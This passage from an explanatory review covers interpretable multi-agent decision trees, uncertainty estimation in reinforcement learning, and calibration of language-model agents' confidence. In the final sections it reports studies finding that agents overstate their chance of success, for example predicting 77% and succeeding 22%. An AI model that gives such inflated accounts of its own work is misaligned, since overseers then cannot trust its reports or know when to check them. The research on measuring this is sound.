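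The paper sets the number of initial tests at 2 ln *B* per team, rounded up, but an implementation may need to change this. With 100 teams and a budget of 1,000 runs, as in the traffic experiments, the formula would require 14 runs per team, or 1,400 in total, which is more than the budget.

### How well the teams performed

Chen and colleagues compared the three algorithms on two games and two simulated roads, using trees of depth 4 and 10 random seeds. The Ingolstadt simulation covers an afternoon rush hour, with one agent at each of the seven junctions. In the game of cooperative navigation, three agents have to spread out over three targets without colliding, and the penalty depends on their distance from the targets and the number of collisions. In this table, lower is better and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

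| Controller | Ingolstadt: queue length | Ingolstadt: run time (seconds) | Navigation: penalty | Navigation: run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 23.0 ± 1.1 | – | 122.7 ± 1.7 | – |
| IVIPER | 21.5 ± 2.1 | 75,710 ± 441 | 160.9 ± 4.3 | 2,445 ± 9 |
| MAVIPER | 24.3 ± 2.5 | 52,317 ± 6,280 | 144.4 ± 2.1 | 21,189 ± 409 |
| HYDRAVIPER | 19.8 ± 1.5 | 11,204 ± 67 | 144.5 ± 2.7 | 206 ± 11 |

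In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees produced shorter queues than the networks they imitated, and they trained in about three hours, compared with 21 for IVIPER. The queues may have been shorter because HYDRAVIPER picks the best of many teams by their results. Its advantage over IVIPER in queue length is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. Another table in the paper gives IVIPER's interval as ±2.9, which would make the overlap larger.

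The Ingolstadt results give little support to the idea that trees need joint training. IVIPER's separately trained trees did about as well as the networks, and MAVIPER's jointly trained trees had the longest average queues. The results depended much more on whether the training data included states that the trees themselves reached. Trees fitted only to recordings of the networks had an average queue length of 169.

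The results from cooperative navigation are better evidence for coordination. MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER both did clearly better than IVIPER, and HYDRAVIPER was about 100 times as fast as MAVIPER. Replacing HYDRAVIPER's team weights with IVIPER's individual weights also made its results worse. But no team of trees did as well as the networks, and HYDRAVIPER's penalty was 18% higher than theirs. When data were limited, trees of depth 5 did slightly worse than trees of depth 4, perhaps because there were too few runs to coordinate the larger trees.

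For physical deception, Chen and colleagues reported that the defenders' average reward was 8.2 for the networks, 6.9 for IVIPER and 7.7 for both MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER. These differences look small next to the success rates in the earlier paper, which were 90% for the networks, 32% for IVIPER and 76% for MAVIPER. *MAVIPER* explains that the reward depends partly on how well the adversary plays, so poor defenders can earn a similar reward to good ones. Tests of a team should therefore also measure directly whether the agents coordinated as intended, for example by covering both targets.

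Teams of trees can also learn directly by reinforcement learning, as in *Cognition to Control* (2026), where people and humanoid robots carry objects together. With three carriers, trees succeeded 70.3% of the time and networks 74.7%. These trees are harder to read than the ones above because each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and each leaf contains a formula for 11 outputs.

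### Readable agents and unreadable teams

All these tests measured how well the trees performed or how long they took to train. Chen and colleagues treat both as stand-ins for practical usefulness, but nobody tested whether traffic engineers could understand the trees or predict what they would do.

A reader who understands each agent's tree may still not understand how the agents behave together. If a tree of depth 4 controls the lights at each junction, an engineer can see why a light turned green by following at most four tests. But to see why traffic backs up three junctions away, the engineer has to work out how each tree's decisions change the next tree's inputs. Each tree has up to 16 leaves, so seven trees have up to about 268 million combinations of leaves.

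Some faults arise only from the way agents' actions combine. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a *coordination failure* as a failure that results from incompatible choices, even though each agent takes the best action according to its own estimates. Its method checks the agents' Q-values for warning signs. If agents share a reward and one agent's estimated return is 100 while another's is 20, at least one estimate is badly wrong.

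In most of Gross and colleagues' experiments, testing from starting positions with such a gap exposed more failures than random tests or an evolutionary search. But they counted any run with a low enough reward as a failure, so the results don't show that poor coordination was the cause. The method also checks only the starting position, so it can miss conflicts that develop later.

### Explaining what the team does

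Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise the behaviour of the whole team instead of each agent's rule. Their method is for *decentralised* policies, in which each agent acts on what it can observe itself. There is no central plan, so an investigator can't explain the team's behaviour by forcing a change into the plan and solving it again. The method builds a summary from the agents' logs of one run:

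1. List the tasks that each agent completed, in order.
2. Merge the lists into one diagram, with one node for each task and the names of the agents that did it.
3. Draw an arrow from each task to the next one in the same agent's list.
4. Delete any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary.

Suppose robot 1 removes an obstacle and robot 2 checks the stairs, and then both help to rescue a victim. Robot 3 puts out a fire. A *Hasse diagram*, which shows only the known parts of an order, has arrows from the obstacle and the stairs to the rescue. It has none between the fire and the other tasks, because no robot's log shows which came first.

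To answer questions, the program collects diagrams from many simulated runs. For "when" and "why not" questions, it looks for the shortest logical condition that separates the cases in which the agents complete the task from those in which they don't. It uses "must" for conditions whose order is known and "may" for the others:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim? | They must first remove the obstacle and check the stairs. The fire may also need to be out. |
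| Why don't they rescue the victim when only the obstacle is gone? | Robot 2 must check the stairs first. The fire may also need to be out. |
| What do the robots do after removing the obstacle? | They rescue the victim. They may also check the stairs and put out the fire. |

"Must" can be misleading, because the program infers it from the order of events. If robot 2 always checks the stairs before a rescue but doesn't need to, the answer will still contain "must". "May" can become too common to be useful. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

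The diagrams are small. For nine robots with seven search-and-rescue tasks, each diagram had 8 nodes, compared with 534 for a set of separate graphs for the individual robots. But each diagram covers only one run, while the separate graphs cover 100. In this case all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so showing users only the most common one would leave out nearly everything else the team might do.

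A more basic problem with separate graphs is that the agents' most likely behaviours may never occur together. Suppose exactly one robot fights each fire. Robot 1 does it in 40% of runs, robot 2 in another 40% and robot 3 in the rest. When robots 1 and 2 aren't fighting the fire, each does one of two other tasks, equally often. Fighting the fire is then the most likely task for both, so their graphs side by side suggest that they fight it together, which never happens.

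Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people, who answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it and which tasks had to come first. Participants got 4.25 out of 6 questions right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, in about the same time. They rated the new summaries more complete, but not significantly easier to understand or more satisfying.

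In another study, 21 people used the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions to predict what the robots would do. They did much better with the new explanations than with answers built from the separate graphs, by 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations depending on the type of question. They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven measures.

Differences this large are probably due in part to the design of the test. One question asked participants to select every task that could come after robot 2 checked the stairs. The new explanation listed both the tasks that would come next and those that might, so participants could copy the answer from it. The older explanation left out the tasks that might come next. The study therefore shows that people can use information about uncertain order when they have it. It is weaker evidence that they understood how the robots coordinate. Testing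 that would require questions whose answers weren't in the explanation.

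## Estimating the uncertainty of a reinforcement-learning agent

People who rely on an agent want to know how likely it is to be right, as well as why it chose an action. The strength of the agent's preference for an action is an unreliable guide to whether it is right, because a strong preference can be based on very little experience.

The delivery robot prefers the long corridor because its Q-value is 11.14, compared with 10.71 for the short one, whose door is open 40% of the time. Suppose the 40% comes from ten visits, and the robot found the door open on four of them. The standard error of that estimate is about 15 percentage points, so the short corridor's Q-value is uncertain by about 1.4, more than three times the gap between the corridors. If the 40% came from 1,000 visits, the Q-value would be uncertain by only 0.14. The Q-values and the robot's choice are the same in both cases.

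Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a deep Q-network also gives no estimate of how uncertain its Q-values are. Other policies output a probability for each action, but this too measures preference rather than certainty. A policy might give 50% to each of two familiar corridors because they are equally good, and 99% to a left turn in a building it has never seen. Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that standard networks become overconfident when their inputs are extreme.

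### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose the robot has to take a lift that usually comes at once but is sometimes five minutes late. After thousands of trips, the robot can estimate how often the lift is late but can't predict whether it will be late today. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. According to *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), it has three sources in reinforcement learning: random rewards, random changes of state and randomness in the policy.

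Now suppose there is also a corridor that the robot has never entered, which could be a short cut or a dead end. The robot's uncertainty about the corridor is *epistemic*, which means it comes from lack of knowledge, and a single visit might remove most of it.

A user needs to know whether the lift or the corridor is the problem because the remedies differ. More training won't help with the lift, but sending the robot earlier will. For the corridor, someone can let the robot explore it or tell it to keep out. The user can't tell which problem it is from a forecast such as "a return of 10, give or take 3".

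Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty never shrinks with more data of the same kind, although researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. For example, more trips in a lift would teach a robot nothing about a corridor. A warning about epistemic uncertainty is therefore more useful if it also specifies the situation in which the agent lacks experience.

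### Splitting the variance

An *ensemble* is a set of networks that developers train separately for the same task. Suppose there are *K* networks, and network *k* predicts a mean return μₖ and a variance σₖ² around it. If μ̄ is the average of the means, the total variance is

(1/*K*) Σₖ σₖ² + (1/*K*) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)².

The first term is the average of the networks' predicted variances, so it estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance. The second measures how much the networks' predicted means differ, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty.

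Suppose three networks predict returns of 8, 10 and 12, each with a variance of 4:

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | (4 + 4 + 4) / 3 | 4 |
| Epistemic | ((8 − 10)² + (10 − 10)² + (12 − 10)²) / 3 | 2.67 |
| Total | 4 + 2.67 | 6.67 |

If all three networks had predicted 10, the epistemic part would be zero. If they had predicted 8, 10 and 12, each with zero variance, the aleatoric part would be zero.

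Charpentier and colleagues divide by *K*, as here. Some software divides the epistemic part by *K* − 1, which corrects for having only a small sample of the networks that training could have produced. This would make the epistemic part 4, so a report should state which formula it uses.

Three networks are also too few for a reliable estimate. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, derive how much the estimate varies by chance for idealised, infinitely wide networks. By their formula, an estimate from three networks has a 39% chance of being less than half the true value, compared with under 7% for 15 networks.

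### Four ways to produce the estimates

| Method | Procedure | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Train several networks separately and compare their predictions | Several networks to train, store and run | The networks agree in unfamiliar states because they had similar training |
| Dropout at run time | Run one network many times, switching off random units each time | One network to train, many runs per decision | The spread need not shrink as the agent gains experience |
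| Evidential network | Train one network to output a distribution over possible means and variances | One run per decision | The epistemic estimate may have little to do with the true uncertainty |
| Distribution of returns | Train a network to output many points of the distribution of returns | One run per decision, or two to separate the kinds of uncertainty | In unfamiliar states, the spread mixes chance with lack of knowledge |

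Ensembles are the simplest method to understand but require the most computation. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used between five and ten networks and found no appreciable improvement beyond ten. Putting several output layers on one shared network takes less computation, and *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for a driving agent. But an error in the shared part affects every output, so it may not show up as disagreement between them.

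*Dropout* switches off random units of a network during training, usually to stop it from memorising the data. Leaving dropout on at run time makes the output slightly different on each run, and the variance formula is then applied to these outputs as if they came from separate networks.

An *evidential network* needs only one run. In a common version, its outputs include an estimate of the aleatoric variance and a number *v*, which acts like a count of the observations behind the prediction. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by *v*. With an aleatoric variance of 4, a *v* of 1.5 gives the same 2.67 as the three networks above, and a *v* of 100 gives 0.04. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) used this approach in an agent for small Atari games. In a particle-physics application, *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and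 Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification* (2025) found that ensembles and dropout took ten times as long to run as an evidential network.

Because *v* is itself a prediction, it may be unreliable. Young cites a proof that ordinary training does not push a network to estimate this kind of uncertainty accurately. PostNet, an evidential method that Charpentier and colleagues tested, instead estimates how densely the training data cover the region around the current state. Where there are almost no data, it returns a default estimate with very high uncertainty.

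In *distributional* reinforcement learning, the network outputs quantiles of the return, such as the value that the return falls below 10% of the time. In familiar states, their spread is a good measure of aleatoric uncertainty. In unfamiliar states, the quantiles themselves may be wrong. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare two networks. Suppose they output these quantiles for the corridor that the robot has never entered:

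| | Low | Middle | High | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 10 | 18 | 42.7 |
| Network B | 9 | 10 | 11 | 0.7 |

Anyone who had only network A would conclude that the corridor is very risky. Clements and colleagues count as aleatoric only the spread that the networks share, measured by the covariance of their quantiles, which is 5.3 here. The epistemic part is half the average squared difference between matching quantiles, or 16.3, so most of the apparent risk is lack of knowledge.

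One experiment compared two ways of measuring aleatoric uncertainty. An agent could walk along a windy cliff edge, for an average return of 4.8, or take a safe path that always returned 4. Agents that subtracted a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty learned to take the safe path. The agent that measured this uncertainty by the spread of one network's quantiles took longer to learn this, and fell off the cliff more often, than the agent that compared two networks.

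### Uncertainty about the rest of the route

If a robot is in a familiar lobby but about to take a route through an unfamiliar corridor, an uncertainty estimate that covers only the current step will be misleadingly low. Zanger and colleagues call this single-step uncertainty *myopic* and contrast it with uncertainty about the value, meaning the whole future return.

In their test, an agent learned from recordings of a policy that opened coloured doors expertly but always failed in certain cases, such as when the door was on the north wall. At the start of each run, the agent could reject some of the colours, and it then had to find a door of one of the remaining colours. A good estimate would lead it to reject the tasks for which the recordings were no help:

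| How the agent chose what to reject | Return, smallest grid | Return, largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Novelty of the current step | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Disagreement among 3 networks | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Disagreement among 15 networks | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Disagreement among 35 networks | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Zanger and colleagues' single model | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Novelty did worse than random rejection, because most starting situations appeared in the recordings whether or not the recorded policy could do the task.

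Zanger and colleagues train a single network on a problem with a known answer. They create a random function, calculate the rewards for which that function would give the correct Q-values, and train the network on the recorded states with those artificial rewards. The network can recover the function only if the recordings cover everything the policy would go on to do, so its error measures how much is missing from the recordings. In their idealised analysis, the expected error equals the variance of an ensemble.

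### Tests of the methods

In 2022, Charpentier and colleagues set out four requirements for an agent's uncertainty estimates. Two involve *sampling* from an uncertainty, which means drawing a random value for each action from the estimated distribution and taking the action with the highest value.

1. As the agent trains in an environment, its epistemic uncertainty there should fall.
2. During training, an agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty should learn from less experience than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
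3. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
4. An agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty should also perform better in new environments.

Researchers added dropout, an ensemble, PostNet and deep kernel learning to deep Q-networks and trained the networks on three simple control tasks. Sampling from epistemic uncertainty worked better than sampling from aleatoric uncertainty for dropout, the ensemble and PostNet. Deep kernel learning doesn't separate the two. Only PostNet's epistemic uncertainty fell during training. PostNet and deep kernel learning were very good at recognising unfamiliar states, while dropout and the ensemble were poor at it.

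These results supported the case for evidential methods, but the main detection test replaced the agent's observations with pure noise, which is much easier to recognise than a realistic fault. Some of the researchers had also developed PostNet.

Evidential networks have done less well in newer tests. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, using prediction problems for which they could calculate the true uncertainty. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs from random functions with known noise. The rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and an evidential network was one of the two worst methods. The correlations were higher for aleatoric uncertainty, from 0.42 to 0.86. The comparison did not include PostNet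 or any problems involving an agent.

Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines and checked whether their epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. In this table, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Method | All wines | Red and white wines equally far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (VLGP) | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
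| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |

A Gaussian process bases its uncertainty largely on distance from the training data. It identified red wines as unfamiliar almost perfectly when they were far from the training data, but did barely better than chance when they differed only in how their features combined. A method that passes one test for unfamiliar inputs may therefore fail another.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors, including ensemble disagreement, on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several accurately detected corrupted observations, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were difficult to detect. For example, if a delivery robot's camera lags by a second, every image it receives is still a normal picture of the building.

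### Networks that agree for the wrong reason

Disagreement between the networks reveals a gap in the agent's knowledge only if they generalise differently to situations where it has little experience. Some training methods make this less likely. *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (2022) describes two such methods, which train every network on the same batches of experience towards the same averaged targets.

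Separately trained networks can also converge on the same answer. Suppose they learn from many buildings, and a certain corridor is always clear in half of them and always blocked in the other half. For a new building, well-trained networks all predict a 50% chance that the corridor is clear, which is the best prediction available. Because they don't disagree, the variance formula attributes all the uncertainty to chance, even though one look down the corridor would show whether it is clear. Young trained eight networks on a problem of this form. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

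Disagreement between models can also be too high. Young shows that, for a simple linear model with too little data, doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadruples the variance between models, even though the data are the same. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) proposes that operators use disagreement to decide whether to deploy a policy, but a threshold that works for one training set-up may be wrong for another.

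Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, show another failure in an ensemble of ten networks. Trained on separate clusters of data, the networks agreed closely in the gaps between clusters, where they had no data. A standard remedy is to add a different fixed random function to each network. Training cancels this function only where there are data, so the networks should disagree where there are none. The usual random functions were too close to straight lines to help in the gaps. Functions that varied more did help, but someone has to choose how quickly they vary, and the method assumes that the distance between two states reflects how similar they are.

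In reinforcement learning, the functions added by this remedy act like noise in the reward, because agents learn Q-values partly from their own predictions for the next state. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore train the value and the uncertainty separately. On a task of swinging up a pole, this made the uncertainty a better indicator of unfamiliar states and of the actual errors in the Q-values. Their final algorithm explores better by tracking only the size of the remaining uncertainty, not its direction. It no longer provides a distribution of possible Q-values, so the earlier version is more suitable for reporting a range to a user.

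### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Suppose the door on the short corridor is locked every Friday, but the network doesn't receive the day of the week as an input. It will treat the closures as random, and so will every other network in an ensemble. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that when a model is systematically wrong, the usual methods overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. A high aleatoric estimate therefore doesn't prove that the uncertainty can't be reduced.

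*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) goes further and concludes that uncertainty cannot be split exactly into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It cites experiments in which the two kinds of estimate did about equally well, both at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement between human labellers.

Some of this overlap is real, because noisy situations are also harder to learn about. In Wizgall and colleagues' problems, the true aleatoric uncertainty correlated at 0.42 with the epistemic variance. Many methods produced estimates that were more strongly correlated than this. For one method the two estimates were perfectly correlated, so the second added no information about which inputs were more uncertain.

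Training separate parts of a network on separate targets can reduce the overlap between estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses prediction errors as the target for epistemic uncertainty and persistent ambiguity in the labels as the target for aleatoric uncertainty. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks, none of which involved an agent.

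For an agent, a simulator can take the place of human labellers in supplying a target for uncertainty estimates. An investigator can reset the simulator to one state many times, run the policy from there with new random events each time, and measure the variance of the returns. If the simulator models chance correctly, this is the aleatoric variance for that state, measured directly rather than inferred from a network. If the agent's own aleatoric estimate is much higher, it probably includes uncertainty that the agent could reduce by learning.

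## Estimating the confidence of a language-model agent over many steps

Suppose a language-model agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and either issues the refund or writes back. An agent like this usually has no Q-values, so a supervisor can't measure its uncertainty by comparing them across networks. The supervisor instead needs an estimate of the probability that the whole task will succeed or, once the agent has finished, that it has succeeded.

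A language model can estimate its chance of completing a task, but the estimate is often far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after tasks. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time.

### Measuring whether confidence is right

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the actual frequency of success, so that the agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80%. The most common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, we group the tasks by confidence, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here are 100 refund requests:

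| Confidence | Requests | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Share of requests × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| **Total** | 100 | 65 | 65% | | **ECE = 0.185** |

A program that ignored the requests and always answered "65%" would have an ECE of zero, but it would not help anyone decide which requests to check. A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The refund agent scores 0.55, so its confidence is little help in identifying which requests went wrong.

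The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The agent scores 0.268, worse than the 0.228 it would get by always answering "65%". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses all three measures to assess whether an agent's confidence helps users decide when to act on its work and when to check it.

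### Four sources of confidence

The first source of a confidence estimate is the probabilities that the language model gave to the tokens it chose. If a tool call consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.65. The product shrinks as text gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.87 here. This method needs no extra runs, but the probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

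Token probabilities have the same weakness as a neural policy's action probabilities. A low probability can mean either that the model doesn't know what to do or that it has several good options. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open problem.

The second source is the agent's own statement of its confidence, in words such as "fairly sure" or, more often in research, as a number. This works with any model and takes at most one extra call. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made afterwards, even though the agent had less information. The differences were not always significant. They got the best calibration by asking the agent to look for bugs in its work.

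Agreement between repeated runs is the third source. Suppose the agent looks up the order and checks the policy in two runs, then issues a refund in one and writes to the customer in the other. The runs share two of the four kinds of action, so their agreement is 0.5. A second language model can also judge whether both runs reached the same outcome. With either method, agreement will be perfect if the agent misreads the policy in the same way every time. Like replays, repeated runs need simulated tools.

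Finally, a program can check the whole trajectory for signs of trouble, such as the number of steps or a sudden fall in token probabilities. It learns from past runs with known outcomes how to turn these signs into a probability of success.

### From steps to a whole task

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each step is right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and all of them have to be right, the chance of success is

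0.95²⁰ = 36%.

Real steps are not independent, so we can infer very little about the whole task from a 95% success rate for each step. That rate could mean that 95% of runs have no errors and the rest fail at every step, or that every run contains exactly one error.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, therefore distinguish two kinds of calibration. An agent has *step-level* calibration if, for example, 95% of the steps to which it gives 95% are right. It has *trajectory-level* calibration if, at each point in a run, its estimate of final success matches how often such runs succeed. The first doesn't guarantee the second. For two steps with success rates *p* and *q* and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

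*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

With two steps at 95%, this is 90.3% if ρ is 0 and 92.6% if ρ is 0.5.

The difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance of error at each step until its first error, such as opening the wrong customer's account, which makes every later step wrong too. Step 1 is then right in 98% of runs, step 2 in 96% and step 20 in only 67%. Multiplying all 20 of these rates gives 1.4%, but 67% of runs contain no error. The product is too low because it counts the same early error at every later step. The correct calculation multiplies each step's chance of success *given that all the earlier steps succeeded*, which gives 0.98²⁰ = 67%.

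Repairing errors also raises the chance that a task succeeds. If each step of a 20-step task has an independent 5% chance of an error, and the agent repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of success rises from 36% to 82%.

Lin and colleagues measured both effects in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent had up to 50 steps to complete a task. They counted a step as right if it did not take the agent further from the goal. With the language model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave an estimate that 49% of runs would have no wrong step, but the actual share was 62%. Over all 50 steps, the estimate was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

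In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before its first wrong step, but only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent undoing the error. Task difficulty may also contribute, because harder tasks lead to more errors and more failures. The agent's average confidence in its first wrong action was 86%.

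Multiplying an agent's *stated* confidences creates another problem, because small exaggerations compound. Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions. The expected calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers, but between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product over a chain.

### Rules for combining steps

The product is only one way to turn several confidences into one. Suppose an agent's confidence in four steps is 95%, 60%, 95% and 95%:

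| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 51% | Treats the steps as independent and ignores repairs |
| Minimum | 60% | Ignores every step except the weakest |
| Average | 86% | Can hide one disastrous step among many good ones |
| Last step | 95% | Misses an early error that the agent never noticed |

Oh and colleagues put these rules into a common framework. They define the uncertainty of a trajectory as

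*U*(request) + Σᵢ [*U*(action *i*) + *U*(observation *i*)],

where each term depends on what came before, and an observation is whatever a user or tool sends back. If *U* is the negative logarithm of a probability, adding the terms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Most existing methods keep only the actions. Taking the most uncertain action or a weighted average then gives a number no larger than the full sum.

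The observations are hard to include because the agent's model didn't produce them. When Oh and colleagues used an agent's model to estimate how predictable a simulated user's messages were, the results differed markedly from those of the model that had written the messages. The simple rules also don't account for an agent's ability to reduce its uncertainty. If the refund agent asks which order the customer means, the reply may settle everything that follows, but an average counts the question like any other step. On one set of customer-service tasks, the average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

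Tests have not shown any one of the rules to be best. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, applied them to the token probabilities of five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support, averaging the steps gave an AUROC of 0.73. Using the first step alone gave 0.23, so confidence measured that way was usually higher in failed runs than in successful ones. For gpt-4o-mini, the minimum of a length-adjusted score gave 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom. Of the 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task, 91 did worse than chance. Anyone who uses token probabilities therefore has to test the rule on the model and kind of task they plan to use it for.

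### Confidence during a run

A supervisor may want to step in before the agent has finished, so the estimate has to be right along the way. Lin and colleagues had agents state their chance of final success at every step. They tested two models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, with at most six steps, and two more on ALFWorld. The table shows the average stated chance minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence:

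| Model and task | Success rate | Early in the run | Late in the run | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 | 0.209 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 | 0.650 |

All four agents became more overconfident later in their runs, although the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 estimates. Successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs still going near the limit are mostly failing, and the agents didn't lower their estimates enough to reflect this. The ECE in the last column hides this pattern because it combines all the steps, so Qwen2.5-32B's 0.125 mixes early underconfidence with late overconfidence.

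In ALFWorld, both agents were underconfident about their individual actions throughout. They were most underconfident near the end, when they were also most overconfident about the task as a whole. Checking one kind of confidence therefore doesn't show whether the other is reliable.

Lin and colleagues also compared the agents' estimates with a formula based only on how many steps had passed. In ALFWorld, the formula had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, while the agent's own estimates had 0.53. For Llama, the formula had 0.77 and the agent's estimates had 0.29. Gemini's estimates on HotpotQA ranked its runs better than the formula, which did no better than chance because nearly all the runs were short. Counting steps takes almost no computation, so the formula is a sensible minimum standard for any estimate made during a run.

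### What each signal costs

Bouchard and Chauhan compared estimates made after the run. For each task, they recorded one run and predicted whether it had succeeded, using three further runs to measure agreement:

| Signal | Extra runs | Other model calls | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Agent's assessment of its own run | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Agreement in kinds of action | 3 | 0 | 0.71 |
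| Agreement in the final message | 3 | 6, to a small model | 0.60 |
| Agreement in outcome, judged by a second model | 3 | 3 | 0.69 |

The averages are optimistic because they use the best-scoring version in each category for each model and set of tasks, and nobody could have known in advance which version that would be. This favours categories with many versions, such as token probabilities, over the judged outcome, which has only one. Many of the differences could also be due to chance, and one set had only 50 tasks.

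Agreement works badly when an agent nearly always fails. On the telecom tasks, where gpt-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, the judged outcome had an AUROC of 0.34. Failed runs usually resemble one another, so a rare success agrees less with the other runs. Repeating only the agent's next action at each step is a poor substitute for repeating the whole run. It reached an AUROC of at most 0.59 in a test on airline tasks.

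Oh and colleagues consider repeated runs infeasible for long tasks because of the cost, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan often found them the most informative signal. Both can be right, since three extra runs roughly quadruple the cost of a task, which may be acceptable for a large payment but not for every customer enquiry. Taking ten samples at every step of a 50-step run would require 500 generations.

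Bouchard and Chauhan recommend stated confidence as the best option that takes little computation, while Lin and colleagues found it worse than a step count in ALFWorld. Timing may partly explain the difference, since Bouchard and Chauhan asked about a nearly complete record and Lin and colleagues asked during the run. Bouchard and Chauhan's main comparison also doesn't include a step count. In tests by Oh and colleagues on similar customer-service tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.69, and token probabilities had one between 0.47 and 0.66.

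### How tools change confidence

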